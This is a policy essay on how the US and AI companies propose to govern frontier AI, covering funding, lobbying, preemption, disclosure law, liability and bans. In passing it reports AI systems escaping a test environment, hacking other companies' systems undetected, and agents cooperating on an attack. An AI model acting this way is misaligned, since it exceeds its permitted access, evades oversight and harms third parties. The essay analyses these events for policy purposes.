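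More money would not give CAISSI's findings more weight. Transformer notes that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let publication resume. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The move carries a risk of political interference, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found some people who thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

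Congress could fix much of this by giving CAISI a legal mandate, a right to information and a budget funded partly by fees on developers. US nuclear operators already pay most of their regulator's costs. The sums are small enough that the funding shortage looks like a political choice.

### Influence over the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "designed and operated primarily for" the benefit of the industry it covers. If a rule would cost a few companies $100 million and save 100 million people $2 each, it would do more good than harm. But the companies have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly any of the people who would benefit will spend an afternoon learning about the rule, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

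Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. Industries can also use regulation to keep out rivals. Stigler pointed out that the federal board that licensed airlines had approved no new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

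AI companies have mostly tried to weaken rules. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required Californian developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. After legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

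Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. His concern was reasonable, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the bill's computing threshold. But the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold, so his objection does not explain why that law is so much weaker.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. In July 2025, Senator Wiener added the group's "trust, but verify" approach to SB 53 (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). That version still protected contractors who reported dangers, but by September the bill had lost this protection along with other safety and liability provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025)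 attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In New York, the legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law cut both by 90%.

Stigler's theory fits these changes well, but it does not explain everything. The working group gave independent reasons for starting with transparency. SB 53's main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts nearly all the smaller rivals that critics accuse Anthropic of trying to burden by supporting regulation.

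The industry also tried to influence who would write the next laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors started Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. It named Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's bill, as its first target. Meta set up its own groups, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an organisation that supports safety rules.

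The AI industry's campaign spending achieved little in the November 2026 elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's analysis of the results, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups supporting safety rules did well, though AI seems to have decided few races. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture depends on voters not paying attention, and by then many people were worried about AI agents, jobs and electricity bills. Companies may still have more success when detailed rules are drafted, because few voters follow that process.

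### Which government is in charge?

State legislators also face the risk of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state regulation with an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

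A 2023 Supreme Court decision could make a lawsuit of that kind difficult to win. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. States can therefore regulate some products sold within their borders even when most of the cost falls elsewhere, unless Congress has decided otherwise.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed to Congress in March that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and opposed creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress followed both recommendations and passed no rules of its own for frontier developers, it would abolish laws such as SB 53 without replacing them. The framework would keep states' general consumer protection laws, so California might still be able to pursue its case against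 OpenAI.

There are good arguments for a national law. A developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state, a catastrophe would cross state borders, and federal agencies have intelligence about foreign threats that California does not. But the existing state laws on frontier AI are so similar that companies can largely comply with all of them at once. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it often does with pollution.

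In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required frontier companies to have an auditor licensed by CAISSI. Transformer reports that the draft's preemption of state laws was too broad for most Democrats and "all but killed" the bill's chances in the current Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill that left state laws alone.

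A national law would also have limited reach over developers abroad. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI and AISI had found in July that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and in August it escaped from a test environment. US officials could restrict American companies that host such a model, but they cannot inspect Moonshot's laboratory or retrieve copies that have already been downloaded.

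Domestic rules remain useful even when some developers are foreign. Foreign developers must follow the rules of any large market, such as the EU, where they want customers. The most capable models also still come from American companies, which American law can reach, and models from the Chinese company Moonshot were months behind. Domestic rules can therefore cover the most dangerous abilities when they first appear, but probably cannot contain them for long without agreements with other countries, especially China.

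### Can a government make companies disclose risks?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people or companies to speak, as well as laws that silence them. SB 53 works mainly by making companies publish information, which could become its weakest point.

Courts allow many ordinary disclosure rules. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. A state can usually compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

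The Court limited this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the rule was probably unconstitutional because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and the subject was controversial.

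Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are more relevant to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made large social networks report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the law made online businesses assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects. In the second case, it made no difference that the reports would stay confidential.

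Under these rulings, California can probably require a developer to disclose how much computing power it used, or that its agents broke into another company. A requirement to assess whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because the answer is partly an opinion. But SB 53 concerns deaths and damage, not lawful speech that some people dislike. It also lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds, which makes the law weaker but probably easier to defend in court.

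xAI has already challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law forced it to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That is an encouraging sign for disclosure laws, but not a final ruling, and a summary of data is more factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

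Lawmakers can reduce the danger by asking for facts, such as test scores and incident records, instead of general opinions about safety. They can also regulate conduct directly, for example by requiring companies to keep test agents off the internet. That rule would not make a company publish anything, and it might have protected Hugging Face better than a report.

### What worked for aircraft, medicines and reactors

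Other dangerous industries faced versions of the same obstacles, and governments still made them much safer. Parson argues that efforts to control civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded even though nobody could calculate all the risks in advance. Engineers built in several layers of protection, so that one failure would not cause a disaster. A small number of competent organisations ran the plants, and aircraft had highly standardised designs, which made monitoring easier. People also feared these accidents so much that hardly anyone opposed strict controls in principle.

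Safety laws usually came after people had died. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The law did not require companies to test medicines for safety, and officials could seize this one only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like the officials who seized the elixir, California had to use an old consumer law against OpenAI in 2026.

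| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accidents | Yes | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Measurable safety standards | Yes | Yes, through clinical trials | Yes | Few |
| Official approval before sale or operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few places to inspect | Few manufacturers, many aircraft | Many factories | Yes | Few for training, many for downloaded models |

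AI accidents are much easier to miss than plane crashes. Three organisations did not notice that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems. Crash investigators can also recover a flight recorder that the airline cannot edit, whereas OpenAI held the records of its agents' behaviour and chose which dates outsiders could examine. The 2026 incidents attracted public attention, but nobody died in the break-ins, so they may not produce the kind of pressure that followed the Grand Canyon collision.

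Setting standards may be a bigger problem. Tests of AI go out of date within months, models can recognise them, and experts disagree about what result would be safe enough. By contrast, a drug trial can compare deaths among patients who did and did not take the medicine. Aviation engineers can test how much load a wing bears before it breaks, and the same physics will apply to next year's wing. Parson lists AI among the technologies that people define so loosely that a rule can easily cover the wrong things. Regulators could start with what they can already measure, such as whether a test environment has internet access or how quickly staff can shut agents down.

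Approval before sale gave regulators a strong way to obtain information, because a company that withheld its evidence could not sell its product. Other systems can also work. American car makers certify their own vehicles, while the government sets national standards, runs crash tests, publishes the results and can order recalls. Such a system would suit frontier AI less well, because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone sells it and a developer cannot recall published weights.

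Even strong regulators can depend too much on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and Boeing staff misled the agency about a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulation can also go too far. Parson suggests that the precautions built into nuclear power may be excessive, and compares the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that experts projected from Chernobyl with the 13,200 deaths a year from US coal power in 2010, by one estimate. Strict nuclear rules may have led to more deaths if they kept people using coal.

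The industries in the table mostly sold finished products or services, but much of the risk from AI arises during research. Governments have sometimes paused dangerous research, as when the United States stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. Parson notes that public funding made such controls easier and that regulators could work with a small, closely connected group of scientists. Frontier AI researchers are also a fairly small group, but investors and customers pay for their work, so a government cannot stop that work by withholding grants.

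## Who should have the power to stop a company?

A government that doesn't fund a frontier developer can't stop it by withholding grants, so it would need legal authority. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't let officials stop a model, and the EU's AI Office has to find a problem before it can act. Five large developers have published their views on who should have more authority. Microsoft's *Governing AI* dates from May 2023. The others appeared in the summer of 2026: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* later that month, and Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Mark Zuckerberg, on 10 August.

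| Proposal | Who decides on a release | Main evidence | Could an outsider stop it? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer, subject to a government agency | The developer's reports and an independent evaluation | Yes, for listed violations | Fast review by a court |
| Google | The developer, under an industry-funded body's rules | The developer's own statement and annual audits | Unclear | Not set out |
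| OpenAI | The developer | A compulsory government test | No | Not needed, since the advice does not bind |
| Microsoft | A new regulator | Risk assessments and outside tests | Yes, by refusing a licence | Left to governments |
| Meta | The developer's board | The company's own safety criteria | No | None |

### Anthropic's agency

Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would include well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell, which SB 53 mostly exempts. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review.

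A government agency would look for four violations: the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports and evaluation; the evaluator was unqualified or too close to the company; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer or evaluator found that the company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. If it found one, the agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

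Anthropic presents these powers as options for lawmakers and suggests ways to limit them. For example, lawmakers could require the agency to sue the developer rather than give it orders, or bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but it would leave the most important judgement to the evaluator. If a well-qualified evaluator with good access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could do nothing. The developer would usually choose that evaluator, though Anthropic suggests random assignment in high-stakes cases.

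The agency would also have less power before a release than the word "block" suggests. The system card is due only when the developer releases a model, and the evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, which could be almost six months old. The agency might therefore learn of a danger after customers had the model, and its usual remedy would be to hold back the next one. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident is nearly the same as SB 53's and would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

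Anthropic already publishes most of the documents it wants to make compulsory, so the duties would burden it less than they would a more secretive rival. It would also worry less about careless competitors overtaking it whenever it delayed a model. But it would take a real risk, because an agency could stop its next release after it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

### A tester without a veto

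OpenAI wants Congress to make the government's testing centre, still called CAISI in June, permanent and much stronger. Once the centre had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

Even advice could have some force, because a company that released a model against the government's published advice would find it hard to argue in court that nobody had foreseen the harm. But OpenAI's proposal would also let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers. Developers would then benefit from keeping CAISI underfunded, and its regular budget for 2026 was only $10 million.

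The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. OpenAI would benefit sooner from another part of the plan, which would have the federal law override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only for the specific functions the federal law covered, and only if that law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

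OpenAI used to favour more government control. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license the most capable models, and Microsoft endorsed the idea a week later. OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its mind, including fear of political interference. It also has far more revenue to lose from a refusal than it did in 2023.

### Google's industry body

Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which developers would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO could pay market salaries, which would help with the shortage of experts in government. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

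At first, auditors would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before they finished the report. They would then send the final report confidentially to the FARO. Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, evaluators could publish almost anything except confidential information. Google also wants other countries to accept the FARO's verification automatically. That could be valuable to Google, which now faces stricter rules in Europe.

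It is unclear how compulsory Google's plan would be. Google compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but its own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) interprets the plan as certification rather than a government power to block.

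Google uses the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, as one of its models for regulating AI. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the federal securities regulator and then to a court. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already setting up a similar body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that it has no government supervisor. Without one, the companies would write their own rules and could leave the body if they disliked them.

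Google's plan also separates frontier models from everyday AI products, which would remain mostly under existing law. Google sells many such products. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this distinction lets the company help decide which harms deserve special attention.

### Do licences protect the largest companies?

Microsoft's 2023 plan went further than any of the 2026 proposals. A new regulator would license the training and release of highly capable models. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and let internal and external experts test the model at several checkpoints. The data centres would need licences too, and their operators might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

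This is the only one of the five plans that would let an official intervene before a model exists. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. A company can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor, so a regulator worried about automated research needs some power over training or internal use.

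Licences could also protect established companies from competition. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees specialising in the governance of new technologies. A start-up would have to hire such people before earning anything. Microsoft also rents out data centres, and a rule that developers must use licensed ones could bring it customers. Open-weight models would fare worst, because a developer cannot promise that everyone who downloads a model will run it in a licensed data centre.

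Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly all small companies, and that chips already cost far more than compliance would. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At $350,000 a year for a technical employee, that labor would cost roughly $180,000, or less than 0.04% of revenue for a company just above Anthropic's $500 million threshold.

This answer deals well with the cost of testing but less well with delay. A company with one product may not survive a six-month wait for a licence, while Google can rely on income from its other businesses. A fixed deadline for licensing decisions would help if the regulator had the money to meet it. Lawmakers could also publish the criteria, so that a new company would know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal in court.

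### Meta's case against waiting

Zuckerberg rejects compulsory delays before release. He argues that slowing American models by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead, and that the greatest danger is a few institutions keeping superintelligence for themselves. He writes that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but that justice would improve if everyone did. He thinks wide access would also improve computer security, because defenders could use the models to repair their systems.

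The argument is weaker for biology, where Amodei has argued that attackers may have the advantage. Zuckerberg concedes that there are few precedents for judging this risk and says that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples emerge. But if the first example is a pandemic, that change could come far too late.

Unlike the other companies' plans, his would have developers share copies of their models with the government during training and lend it technical staff, so that officials could secure critical systems before release. Officials would learn about a dangerous model earlier than under OpenAI's plan, but they would get no power to stop it, and the public would learn nothing.

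Meta is also giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that it would be in nobody's interest for him to be the "sole decision-maker". But he still has enough votes to replace directors who refuse a release. The timing was awkward too, because the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

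Meta would gain from fast releases because it wants to give personal AI agents to billions of people. It also wants the law to protect distillation, which helps any developer trying to catch up with the leaders.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can influence companies without approving each model. A developer that has to pay for the harm it carelessly causes has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records. Anthropic says obeying a federal safety law should not protect a company from liability under other laws, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors".

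The threat of a lawsuit works best when the harm is moderate and easy to trace. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $1.5 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It would save society $150 million on average, so it is worth taking. But a company with only $150 billion to lose would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the precaution would save the company just $15 million on average. If it considered only its own money, it would skip the precaution.

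The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one. Hugging Face's losses, for example, might be far smaller than the harm risked by letting hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack. Courts would find this difficult because they would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

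Governments could also make developers buy insurance. American nuclear operators must have $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

If the law required developers to insure a model before releasing it, an insurer could demand inspections, charge careless developers more, and block a release by refusing coverage. A private underwriter would then have a power that no American official has now. Unlike most auditors, the insurer would lose money if it approved a dangerous model. But insurers set prices from records of past accidents, and none exist for AI catastrophes. Insurers might charge so much that only the richest companies could operate, or they might set a low limit on payouts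 and pay little attention to the risk of damage above it.

### Public shares and public laboratories

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Critics quoted in the article called the idea "nutty" and predicted that companies would move abroad.

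Shares bring control only if they carry enough votes. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so a public fund could own a large part of either company through ordinary shares and still have little say in its decisions. Public ownership might even weaken safety rules. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would cost about $340 billion a year, and a government that had promised voters this money would be reluctant to pause the companies that earned it.

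A public laboratory would give the government direct control over at least one developer. It could study dangerous abilities without having to sell a product, and train experts who could check companies' claims. It would need tens of billions of dollars a year to compete with Anthropic. A smaller laboratory could still run large tests, but it would have no authority over private companies unless the law gave it some, and it would answer to whichever politicians controlled its budget.

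### Asking citizens

Polls suggest that many Americans want more caution than their government does. Austin cites surveys in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. In another survey, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These answers show the general direction people favour, but people answer polls quickly and do not have to choose between particular rules.

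A citizens' assembly gives people more time to consider a question. Organisers choose members at random, usually so that the group resembles the population, and pay for them to hear experts and discuss the question over several weekends. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended a liberal law in 2017. A year later, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. France's 150-member climate convention had less success. It made detailed proposals in 2020, but the government weakened or dropped many of them, although President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered.

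An assembly could decide how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical research, or which decisions a company should never make alone. A regulator could then apply those answers to particular models. The assembly could not review every new model itself, since several might come out before it finished. Companies have run smaller exercises of their own. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model, but the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

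*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for civil society to be represented in the process. This would be quicker to arrange than an assembly, but someone would have to choose the representatives, and the best-funded groups would have an advantage.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.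 People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

Unlike most of the companies' proposals, the bill would cover models that are never released. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their announcement that today's models can already automate such research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems now in use. It also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

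A company cannot easily tell in advance which traits "could lead to" superintelligence, and a prosecutor would have wide freedom to choose whom to charge. Even the main definition might cover some models on sale today, since they match skilled people at many kinds of work. The sponsors may well want to outlaw some current systems, but if so they should define them more precisely.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Chinese developers are only months behind, so an American ban could put them in the lead. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent this. Those agreements would need a reliable way to detect secret training runs.

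In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hoped that some Republicans would support it. Such a bill would target the activity that most worries many researchers, including some at the companies. But lawmakers would still have to decide when ordinary programming help becomes self-improvement. Anthropic's models, for example, already write much of the company's code.

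### When officials have the power

All these plans assume that a government would use its authority for the public's benefit, but events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt this. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could let the government examine certain advanced models before release. The order called this voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Chatham House reports that officials had considered a 90-day period and shortened it after lobbying.

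The government kept the detailed review framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted to know the standards and the process. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. A secret arrangement could harm competition more than a public licensing law, because newcomers could not read the rules.

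The government had already acted without the framework. On 12 June it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, even those in the United States. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that this was a step towards something far worse than formal licensing. A licensing agency would normally have to publish its criteria and give reasons, whereas the public first learned of this order from Anthropic. By July Chatham House was writing about the government's latest "U-turn" on Mythos.

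Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States could now stop a model from spreading but had not settled who should make that decision, what evidence it should be based on, or how the public would know whether it was justified.

Officials can also use their power to try to remove the limits a company sets on the use of its AI. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

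Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar designation under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary. On 5 June, according to Chatham House, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some experts saw the directive as a response to the dispute.

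The department had a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives, and that a private supplier should not normally decide how an army fights. But the government could have bought another product without trying to damage the company. If the same officials had also controlled Anthropic's licence, they could have threatened every product it sold. Any licensing law would need a rule, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, that prohibits an agency from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' test results or dangerous abilities.

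A government can also punish companies for slowing AI development. Austin recounts that in September Trump warned AI companies that they could face criminal and regulatory action if they did so. Companies that agree to pause together risk breaking antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output. The White House Accord seems to permit meetings about safety standards, but Austin points out that the administration could still enforce antitrust law against coordination it dislikes.

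In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography. They issued a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

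There is a good case for keeping such findings secret until engineers can replace the weak systems. But the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it could benefit if a weakness went unrepaired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

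OpenAI's June blueprint would give CAISI, a civilian body, most of the responsibility for frontier AI. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with keeping that power away from the NSA. A civilian agency could more easily explain its decisions in public, but only if the White House let it publish them. In the cryptography case, the public learned of the NSA's request from a newspaper.
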